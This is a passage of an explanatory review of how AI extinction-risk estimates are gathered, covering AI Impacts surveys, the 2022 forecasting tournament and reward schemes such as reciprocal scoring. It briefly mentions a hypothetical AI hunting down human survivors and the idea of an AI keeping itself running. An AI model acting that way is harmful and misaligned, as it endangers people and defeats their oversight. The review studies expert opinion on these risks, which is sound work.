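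The superforecasters' estimate was 70%, even though in the 2022 tournament they put the risk of extinction from AI far below the domain experts' estimate. They evidently think AI is unsafe but doubt that its accidents will grow into a global catastrophe, and the median expert shares much of that doubt. Some forecasters predicted in their written explanations that early disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

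LEAP's answers are hard to reconcile with those of the MIT experts. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The risks surely overlap, so the combined chance is lower. But the LEAP experts gave at most a one-in-four chance of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031, even though their deadline was a year later and their threshold for deaths was far lower.

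Part of the difference must come from MIT's third condition, intangible harm, which LEAP's question leaves out. MIT also counted slow damage such as unemployment, whereas LEAP asked about an event. Another likely cause is what psychologists call unpacking, in which people give more total probability to a list of specific dangers than to a single question that covers them all. Considering 24 dangers one at a time gives a panel more chances to think of ways things could go wrong.

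### Who replies

AI Impacts got no response from 85% of the researchers it contacted for its survey in 2023 and about 90% in December 2024. If worried people are more likely to reply, the results exaggerate how worried the field is. Self-selection can have a large effect. The audience at the Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%, although *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists other differences between the two polls.

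AI Impacts replies that the subject of extinction probably didn't put many people off its survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people didn't know that the survey would ask about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

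AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median risk of 5%, the same as respondents overall. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a survey because they feel strongly about it, so this is good evidence that respondents who were already very worried did not produce the 5% median.

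Some groups replied less often. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to take part, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Only about one in ten of the researchers were women, so this has little effect on the overall result. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to take part and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their underrepresentation lowers the overall estimate.

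These checks are better at ruling out a gross distortion than a moderate one. On the question with five outcomes, 42% of respondents in 2023 gave the worst outcome less than 5%. The response rate was 15%, so if 52% of nonrespondents would have done the same, a majority of all the researchers would be below 5%, and so would the true median. A ten-point difference between people who answer surveys and people who ignore them is plausible. But for the true median to be around 0.1%, nonrespondents would have to think very differently from every subgroup that AI Impacts examined.

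Nonresponse affects the whole field. AI Impacts points out that O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), who surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, had a response rate of 4% and excluded about 20% of the completed surveys. The comparison on exclusions now favors AI Impacts less, because it set aside 23% of the replies to its own December 2024 wave, which came from people it had invited by mistake.

AI Impacts' sample also probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, because it finds researchers to invite through their publications and those companies now publish less in the venues it uses. Interviews can reach some of these people. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes a series in which the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind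 and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, so their answers can't be used to estimate how many insiders are this worried.

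Sceptics also question the surveys' funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both finance work on reducing AI risk, paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts replies that such funding is easy to get, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents, which reduces bias. This is a fair reply to the charge of deliberately slanting the results, but the funding could still subtly influence which questions seem worth asking.

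### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked researchers about nearly the same milestone in two ways. Some estimated when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. The two dates are decades apart in every wave of the survey, although they should be close together because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

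| Survey | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon's work in detail may make full automation seem further off. Respondents may also have thought about physical work only when asked about occupations, or considered what employers would adopt instead of what machines could do.

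Answers also depend on whether a survey asks for years or probabilities. AI Impacts gave half of its respondents probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. It gave the other half dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and asked for the probability by each. In 2023 the first method gave 17 years until a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and the second gave 34 years. Both methods are reasonable, and no one knows which is more accurate. AI Impacts averages their results.

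Answers to the extinction questions were more consistent, but not fully. An outcome caused by loss of control over AI can't be more likely than the same outcome from AI advances of any kind. Yet the version that named human inability to control AI had a median of 10% in 2023, compared with 5% for the general question, and the 2022 medians had the same pattern. Different people answered the two versions, and the shares giving at least 10% were close (51% and 47%), so chance and rounding could explain much of the gap. Naming a mechanism may also make the danger easier to imagine.

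The discrepancy is bigger between the direct question and the one that divides 100% among five outcomes. In 2023 the mean was 16.2% on the direct question and 9% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" on the five-outcome question. For the five-outcome question, respondents had to assume that machines will one day surpass human workers at everything, and the worst category could include terrible outcomes other than extinction and disempowerment. Both features should have made the answer higher. It was probably lower because respondents had to leave room within the 100% for four other outcomes, some of them good. Both medians were 5%, so the effect is mainly on people with high estimates.

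Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to asking about extinction at all, arguing that the framing itself promotes the idea of an existential threat. Answers to open-ended questions give this some support. Portfolio reports that in a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write whatever they liked. But as the same article points out, a person can, without contradiction, give extinction a 5% or 10% chance and still worry more day to day about things that are already happening.

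In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. The spread of false information drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 83% of respondents, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system whose goals people have set wrongly. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents in 2023 answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction from AI, so it did not present extinction as the only thing to fear.

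AI Impacts concedes that combining extinction with disempowerment is a problem, and has some evidence that literal extinction is the smaller part of the combined risk. Several respondents commented on bad outcomes other than extinction, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those in conversation. Newspapers that report the survey as "a 10% chance of extinction" are therefore probably overstating what the median respondent believes.

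### Percentages or "1 in X"

Most surveys ask for a percentage, and a percentage scale leaves little room for rare events. Every probability from one in a hundred down to one in ten million falls between 0% and 1%. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 2% without considering that the true figure could be thousands of times smaller.

The most striking evidence that the way a question is asked affects the answer comes from a survey of college graduates that accompanied the 2022 tournament. The researchers told some participants the odds of other rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were lower than those of people who answered in the usual way by a factor of almost a million. Because the examples and the format changed together, the experiment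 doesn't show which mattered more.

AI Impacts gives four reasons to doubt that its own results have this problem:

- Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% and who wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. It's hard to see how they would get to 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more. If 5% secretly means a tiny number, these answers would need a similar reinterpretation, which is implausible.
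- Only one study has found the effect, in a group with less mathematical training than AI researchers. Even if the effect is real, the lower answers may not be the better ones.
- People who think about AI risk for a long time should eventually come across other rare events to compare it with, and should then lower their estimates. Respondents who have given the subject a lot of thought in fact give similar or slightly higher numbers.

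The first two replies are good arguments against the idea that people round tiny numbers up. They are weaker against the idea that people have no number in mind until someone asks, and then pick one that looks modest on the scale in front of them, such as 5% on a scale from 0 to 100 or one in a million on a scale that starts with lightning. The third reply is sound, but it is a reason to run the experiment on AI researchers. That would be easy, because AI Impacts already gives different versions of its questions to random groups. In their journal article, Grace and colleagues are more cautious than the FAQ and accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents.

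LEAP offers a little evidence that experts can use small numbers when the question calls for them. Its median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is 0.3%, which people would not reach by picking the nearest round percentage. But its medians for 2050 and 2100 are 2% and 5%, which are numbers that people choose by habit.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Many AI researchers are experts in building AI systems but have never studied the argument that such systems could be catastrophic. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that tested 111 AI experts' knowledge of the main ideas in that argument. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that an advanced AI system with almost any goal will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as keeping itself running. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI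 as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with the safety concepts.

Field's finding can be explained in two opposite ways. People who work on AI safety tend to say that experts give low estimates because they haven't met the arguments, and would give higher ones if they had. A sceptic can reply that researchers' first impressions determine how much they learn, because a researcher who finds the basic idea silly doesn't go on to learn the vocabulary, while one who finds it frightening keeps reading. The frightened researchers would then know more about the arguments even if the arguments were wrong. A survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers could test them by teaching the arguments for and against to a randomly chosen half of a group and then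 comparing the two halves' estimates.

The AI Impacts data suggest that the effect on the median is small. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave somewhat higher estimates of extremely bad outcomes, but those who had hardly thought about them still had a median of 5%. This doesn't conflict with Field's result, because Field measured knowledge of particular concepts, while AI Impacts asked how much thought respondents had given to a topic. It is odd, though, that people who "can't remember thinking about this", as one answer option puts it, gave the same median as the whole group. 5% may be a sensible first guess, or it may be what people write when a question sounds serious and they have no particular view.

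### Effort without reward

AI Impacts pays as much for careless answers as for careful ones. Its survey takes about 15 minutes, and respondents must also estimate when machines will be able to perform several tasks and say how society should respond, so they may spend less than a minute on extinction. The MIT experts had to consider their colleagues' reasons, which probably made them more careful, but their answers were anonymous, so nobody's reputation depended on them. LEAP can check its members' forecasts on questions with near deadlines, but this gives them no direct incentive to be careful about 2100.

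People usually defend paying for accuracy by saying that it makes respondents think harder and say what they believe. For AI researchers, the second benefit may matter as much as the first. Someone who wants more funding for safety research has a reason to give a high number, and someone who fears regulation has a reason to give a low one. In an anonymous survey, neither faces a penalty for doing so. Political motives also led some people not to take part. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they had declined, only 12 answered, but two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

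AI Impacts doesn't claim that its respondents are good forecasters. Grace and colleagues note that experts have often predicted poorly in their own subjects, and that answers which differ this much can't mostly be close to the truth. AI Impacts gives two reasons for asking them anyway. First, the surveys disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, whether or not the worried researchers are right. Second, governments have to act on some view of the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. This second reason holds only if the respondents' guesses are more accurate than the alternatives. AI Impacts treats the numbers as rough estimates and says that they are often a better reason for urgent, more thorough analysis than for acting on the exact figures.

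## What did a forecasting tournament on human extinction find?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took participants months, unlike a 15-minute survey, and required them to defend their forecasts to people who disagreed. The organisers hoped this would bring experts' and superforecasters' forecasts closer together, but the two groups finished about as far apart as they had started.

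In the summer of 2021, Ezra Karger, an economist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, applied for a grant to run the tournament. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that many people at the time relied on estimates from *The Precipice*, which were the opinion of one person, the philosopher Toby Ord. Karger could find no systematic survey, and writers used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction. The organisers therefore spent about six months on definitions, and wrote three pages explaining what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI.

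### How the tournament worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk with the institute. Rose Hadshar, who did the same for AI, reverses the two numbers, but Williams's version fits the dropout figures. The superforecasters had earned their title by forecasting such things as foreign election results and the price of gold.

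The organisers recruited superforecasters personally and through a forum for superforecasters, and found experts through an open call. More than 500 people expressed interest, according to a passage of the journal paper quoted in *Deep Analysis*, an unverified, AI-generated comparison of the paper's versions. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. Some fields had few experts, including nuclear weapons, which had only about ten.

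The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from every field, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to work together, and asked for revisions again.
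4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

Every participant had to forecast the main risks to humanity for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection from 45 questions about nearer or less drastic events, such as the cost of the largest AI training run. They explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

Participants voted on which teammates had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. Participants also earned money for accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve soon. For the distant questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, so hardly any of the money depended on whether humanity survives.

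### The estimates

The table gives the median answers for 2100. In each row for a single cause, the experts are specialists in that cause, so the 3% for AI comes from AI experts.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, all causes | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
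| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% | about 1 |
| Catastrophe, all causes | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe (4% compared with 2.13%), but AI about five times more likely to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. Participants who thought extinction unlikely argued that hunting down survivors would be a huge logistical task, and that an AI would have little incentive to make the effort to kill millions of people in remote places.

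Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure shows roughly how likely it thought an AI catastrophe was to end in extinction. The results are relatively close, at 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, so nearly all of their disagreement was about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity in the first place.

### Was the gap widest on AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Their estimates of extinction risk differed by 2.6 points for AI and about 0.5 for nuclear war. But in both cases, the experts' estimates were between seven and eight times the superforecasters'.

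Although AI produced the widest absolute gap between the experts and the superforecasters, the ratio between their estimates was probably much larger for engineered pathogens. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at only 0.01%. If nuclear war was the narrowest gap for extinction, the biology experts' estimate must have been at least half a percentage point higher, or about 50 times the superforecasters' figure.

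Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the better measure depends on the decision. If a government decides how much to spend on prevention by multiplying the chance of extinction by its cost, an eightfold difference in the probability makes an eightfold difference in the result. If it wants to keep the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%, it would have to act if it accepted the experts' estimate of 12%, but not if it accepted the superforecasters' 2%.

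The two groups gave nearly the same estimates for the risk from asteroids, which people can judge using millions of years of evidence. This helps rule out the explanation that experts simply give higher numbers to everything frightening. The groups disagreed about risks with no such record. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about how fragile civilisation is and has little to do with AI.

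### What the two sides disagreed about

The experts and superforecasters didn't disagree mainly about whether powerful AI is coming. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. The groups differed little or not at all on three questions about AI test scores in 2030.

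They disagreed much more about how such systems would affect the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Someone can believe that AI will become very capable and still expect businesses and governments to adopt it slowly, under rules that keep it in check.

In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. Their median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was still only 1%. This doesn't quite fit their other answers. A group that expects advanced AI by 2060 should give AGI by 2070 at least even odds, which would imply at least a 0.5% chance of extinction from AI, more than the 0.38% they gave without the assumption. The questions may have defined advanced AI and AGI differently,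 so the answers don't strictly contradict each other, but the mismatch suggests that the smaller figures are not very precise.

The institute's researchers read the written arguments and found three recurring disputes. The more worried participants expected AI to keep improving quickly, doubted that developers could reliably give it human values, and thought people would deploy it even if it was dangerous. The less worried participants expected progress to slow, were more hopeful that developers could give AI those values, and thought regulation or collective restraint would keep risky systems out of use. Karger warns that this summary reflects the researchers' own understanding of a very large body of text.

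Despite these differences, both groups gave AI the largest share when Hadshar and colleagues asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the risks. When asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the risks, the superforecasters eventually put nuclear war first. They may have thought that AI risk was underfunded in 2022 but not that it was the greatest danger.

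### Why did so few people change their minds?

In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. This would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners weighing weak evidence about the distant future, because such reasoners should treat a well-informed opponent's disagreement as a sign that they may have missed something.

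Karger and colleagues find the result less puzzling if the participants had ordinary human limits and looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Forecasters who do this risk embarrassment over next year's events but are unlikely to be proved wrong about 2100. If this is what happened, opinions should be most extreme on the questions where forecasts are least likely to be checked.

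The paper found that the long-range forecasts of the participants most worried about AI were particularly extreme, but their short-range forecasts weren't. These participants also overestimated others' long-range estimates of AI risk, as if they had assumed their own view was more common than it was.

Both findings have more charitable explanations. A person who thinks AI will become dangerous in 2050 has no reason to predict anything unusual for 2024. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that near the start of the curve, forecasters who expect exponential growth may be hard to distinguish from those who expect a flat line. A quantity that doubles every ten years will be only 15% larger after two years, but more than 200 times as large after 78. Someone who expects that kind of growth should give moderate short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones.

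The worried participants may have misjudged other people's forecasts because they mostly discussed AI with people who were also worried, which gave them reasonable but unrepresentative evidence about what others thought. This would make them poor judges of the other participants' opinions, but not necessarily of AI. The institute also found that the participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. For the same reason, they may not have been better judges of the risks themselves.

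Confirmation bias could equally explain why the superforecasters didn't move. They had earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a year or two, where expecting little change is often a good strategy. Someone with that habit could dismiss every argument for an unprecedented event and face no penalty before 2100. The paper's account of the worried participants doesn't show that their opponents were any more open to persuasion.

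The tournament's format may also be partly to blame. According to a passage from the journal paper quoted in *Deep Analysis*, letting participants identify themselves after the first stage may have been a mistake, because people find it easier to change their minds in private. One participant who commented on the institute's announcement doubted that written comment threads could handle such complicated subjects and wanted to set up calls. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details.

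Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, thought the tournament spread discussion too thinly over 59 questions. In the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says he would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. But a better format might not have helped much. In a later Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people with opposing views on AI risk spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and still barely converged.

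### Dropout and low effort

About a third of the participants left before the end, including 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters. According to the journal paper's figures in *Deep Analysis*, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages. Superforecasters outnumbered experts almost two to one among those who finished, in a tournament meant to test whether either group could persuade the other.

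The published analyses include forecasts from people who left, which limits how much dropout distorts the risk estimates. But including them can make the group look more stubborn than it was, because an expert who quit in July couldn't respond to an argument made in September. This can't be the main reason forecasts changed so little, since the institute found that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

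Some of those who stayed didn't work very hard. One participant complained that most people's notes seemed hastily written, and admitted to losing motivation because everything took so long, including about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the individual answers, also had to set aside some forecasts of exactly zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence could raise the forecast of someone who literally meant zero.

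Astral Codex Ten replies that both groups gave sensible answers to questions where history was a guide. For natural plagues, past centuries suggest a chance of about 20% by 2100, before allowing for better medicine. The experts' 8% and the superforecasters' 4% are both defensible. Most participants also predicted how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency from how often it had done so before. This shows that the typical participant was paying attention, but it is weaker evidence about their answers on AI, where they had no past record to consult.

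### Who counted as an expert?

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Critics therefore suspect that the experts' 3% estimate reflects the views of a community that was already worried before the tournament. A commenter on the institute's announcement adds that experts willing to spend months debating human extinction with strangers are unusual, and may also be more open to unusual conclusions.

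Karger answers that the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier studies, although those studies may have attracted the same kinds of people. He also thinks selection could have had the opposite effect, because the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to prevent a disaster to spend some 50 hours forecasting.

The superforecasters were also self-selected. Three who declined to take part told Karger they thought the experts were wrong and the forecasting wouldn't be enjoyable. If others stayed away for the same reason, the true median for superforecasters is lower than 0.38%, and the gap between the two groups is wider than it was in the tournament.

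The nuclear figures suggest that the experts weren't just repeating effective altruist opinion. In *The Precipice*, a book influential in that movement, Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century. The nuclear experts put the risk of extinction more than five times higher, even though extinction is a narrower event and their forecasts covered a shorter period. This is modest evidence because there were only about ten nuclear experts, and it doesn't show that the AI experts were equally independent.

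### How much did the participants know about AI?

McCluskey reported that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. Many superforecasters told him that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. One was very puzzled by how an AI could understand cause and effect, until McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation.

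A participant on the other side, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, agreed with much of McCluskey's criticism but said that most of the worried participants had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with serious critiques of their position. If both men are right, the tournament measured what intelligent people thought after an introduction to the subject, and the label "AI expert" is too strong.

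Ignorance of the technology can't explain the whole disagreement, because the two groups made similar forecasts of AI test scores in 2030, and the superforecasters still gave a low risk when they assumed AGI by 2070. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. The rest seems to involve war, regulation and human resilience, where an AI engineer has no obvious advantage over a good geopolitical forecaster.

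### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but a leak in 2023 suggested that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million. The experts had forecast $65 million, which Karger expected to be too low as well. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the first 38 questions to resolve, found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about the risk.

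Astral Codex Ten tried to estimate how much the tournament's figures would have risen by mid-2023. On Metaculus, the estimate for an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% in about a year. Raising the superforecasters' 2.13% by the same factor gives about 5%. According to the article, they probably wouldn't have moved that far, because most of them already expected AGI this century but didn't expect it to be so deadly. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most didn't want to change their forecasts.

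In mid-2026, the median expert on the institute's standing panel gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, well below the 12% from the tournament's AI experts. This later figure doesn't suggest that the tournament's estimates were too low because they were made too early. The panel draws on a wider range of experts, though, so the lower figure doesn't mean that anyone became less worried. Choosing different experts can lower the estimate enough to outweigh any increase from nearly four years of rapid AI progress.

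## How can forecasters be rewarded when the answer will never be known?

The organisers of the 2022 tournament couldn't pay anyone for being right about 2100, so they paid participants for predicting each other's answers. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes of this general kind and concludes that the evidence is still too limited to recommend using them.

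### Why ordinary payment fails

Some questions about 2100, such as the size of the world economy, will have answers that somebody can check, but forecasters would have to wait decades for their reward. At a real interest rate of 4%, an organiser would have to promise about $1,800 in 2100 to match the appeal of $100 today.

Forecasters can be rewarded for honesty even when each forecast has only a small chance of being scored. Suppose they predict whether each of ten psychology studies will replicate, and the organiser repeats only one, chosen at random. Honest forecasts still earn the most on average, because the random choice divides the expected penalty for every possible forecast by ten, so the forecast with the smallest penalty stays the same.

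Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, so forecasters do best by reporting no risk. Lehmann notes that a firm would have the same problem if it offered to pay afterwards for forecasts of its own bankruptcy.

One alternative is to pay everyone a flat fee, as most surveys do. Many people answer honestly even when honesty isn't rewarded, so Lehmann argues that any more sophisticated scheme has to beat a flat fee.

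One simple scheme rewards people for giving the same answer as each other. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish created a computer game in which two players saw the same picture and scored points if they typed the same label. The game labelled images cheaply, but it discouraged players from using specialist knowledge. A player who recognised an Iberian lynx would do better to type "lynx", because the other player probably wouldn't know the species.

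### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) try to get better forecasts by rewarding people for predicting what other good forecasters will say. The organiser recruits people with strong records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the square of the error, so missing the median by four percentage points reduces the prize by 16 times as much as missing it by one. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as both groups have finished.

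Whether this rewards honesty depends on what the forecasters expect of each other. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if they all write the same number. Any of these numbers can be stable, because if Anna and Bob write 0, for example, Charlie loses the prize by writing anything else.

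Now suppose Bob and Charlie know Anna always does the work. They can match her answer only by doing the work too, so 500 million is the only stable answer left. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning an answer people settle on when they need to match each other but can't talk.

This argument assumes that everyone who does the work will reach the same answer. Karger and colleagues also analyse a model in which each forecaster gets a separate, noisy but unbiased estimate of the truth. If a forecaster has seen only her own estimate, it is her best guess both of the truth and of what the others will report, so she should report it whether she cares about accuracy or the prize.

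That model leaves out information that everyone shares, which can make a dishonest answer pay more than an honest one. Suppose a well-known report puts a risk at 2%, a forecaster's own evidence points to 6%, and she is right to weight the two equally. Her honest answer is 4%, so she expects the other group's private evidence to point to 4% on average. But the members of that group will also give equal weight to the report's 2%, so their honest answers should average 3%, and she will earn more by writing 3%.

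The others can reason the same way, so she should expect lower answers from them. If everyone cares only about the prize, their answers keep falling until they all write 2%, the figure they knew at the start. If they care equally about the truth and the prize, they settle on about 3.3%.

Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A forecaster on the other team who has read the article can then safely use it in their forecast. This works for facts that other people can look up, but less well for a private judgement that a popular argument is weak.

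### Two studies of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the idea on questions whose answers would become known. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and analysed forecasts from 1,284 of them. The participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups, each with five $100 prizes. One group competed to be closest to the real outcomes, and another to be closest to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel. In the control group, winners were chosen at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and competed on real accuracy.

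The table gives each group's median. The error scores are in standard deviations of the control group's errors, and lower is better.

| | Prizes by lot | Prizes for accuracy | Reciprocal scoring | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the central forecast | −0.34 | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.87 |
| Error across five percentiles | −0.32 | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.82 |
| Minutes spent | 37 | 41 | 44 | 135 |
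| Sources consulted per question | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 2.0 |

For central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did about as well as paying for accuracy, and both clearly beat the lottery. When the researchers also scored how well people had judged their own uncertainty, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than paying for accuracy, and the difference was statistically significant.

Lehmann points out that the study asked participants to predict superforecasters' answers, rather than having two equal groups predict each other. The participants may have expected the superforecasters to know much more than themselves, and the best way to predict such a panel is to look for the truth. The superforecasters also had a reason to be accurate because their own prizes depended on the outcomes, an incentive nobody can offer for a question about extinction.

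In the other study, two teams did predict each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records how many Americans COVID-19 would kill that year, and how many it would kill under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Since most of these futures would never happen, nobody could check the answers directly. The forecasters had two weeks, and earned more the closer their estimates were to the other team's median.

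The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The forecasters expected the most from combining compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would save over 40,000 lives in 2020, and the least from a $20 billion vaccine prize.

Later research supported some of this ranking, including the small benefit of banning large gatherings. It found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had considered the best single policy. However, real orders were often less strict than the one in the forecasting question.

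The teams' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both could read the same epidemiological models and news stories. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring gives people with unusual opinions a reason to hide them. In 2004, the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec proposed a scheme called the Bayesian truth serum that can reward minority opinions. Respondents choose an answer from a list and predict what share of people will choose each answer. They earn more if their own answer is more common than people predicted.

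Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, set out the formula. Leaving aside a small adjustment that they make to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, a respondent who chooses answer k scores

ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j).

Here x_k is the share of people who chose k, and y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The respondent's own prediction for each answer j is p_j. The first term is the information score, which is positive if the answer is more common than predicted. The second is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. (Prelec's general version multiplies the prediction score by a positive constant.)

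Suppose 100 experts answer the question "Is the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at least 5%?" Forty say yes, and each predicts that 35% of the panel will say yes. Sixty say no, and each predicts that 20% will say yes.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Share who chose the answer | 40% | 60% |
| Geometric mean of predictions | 25.0% | 73.6% |
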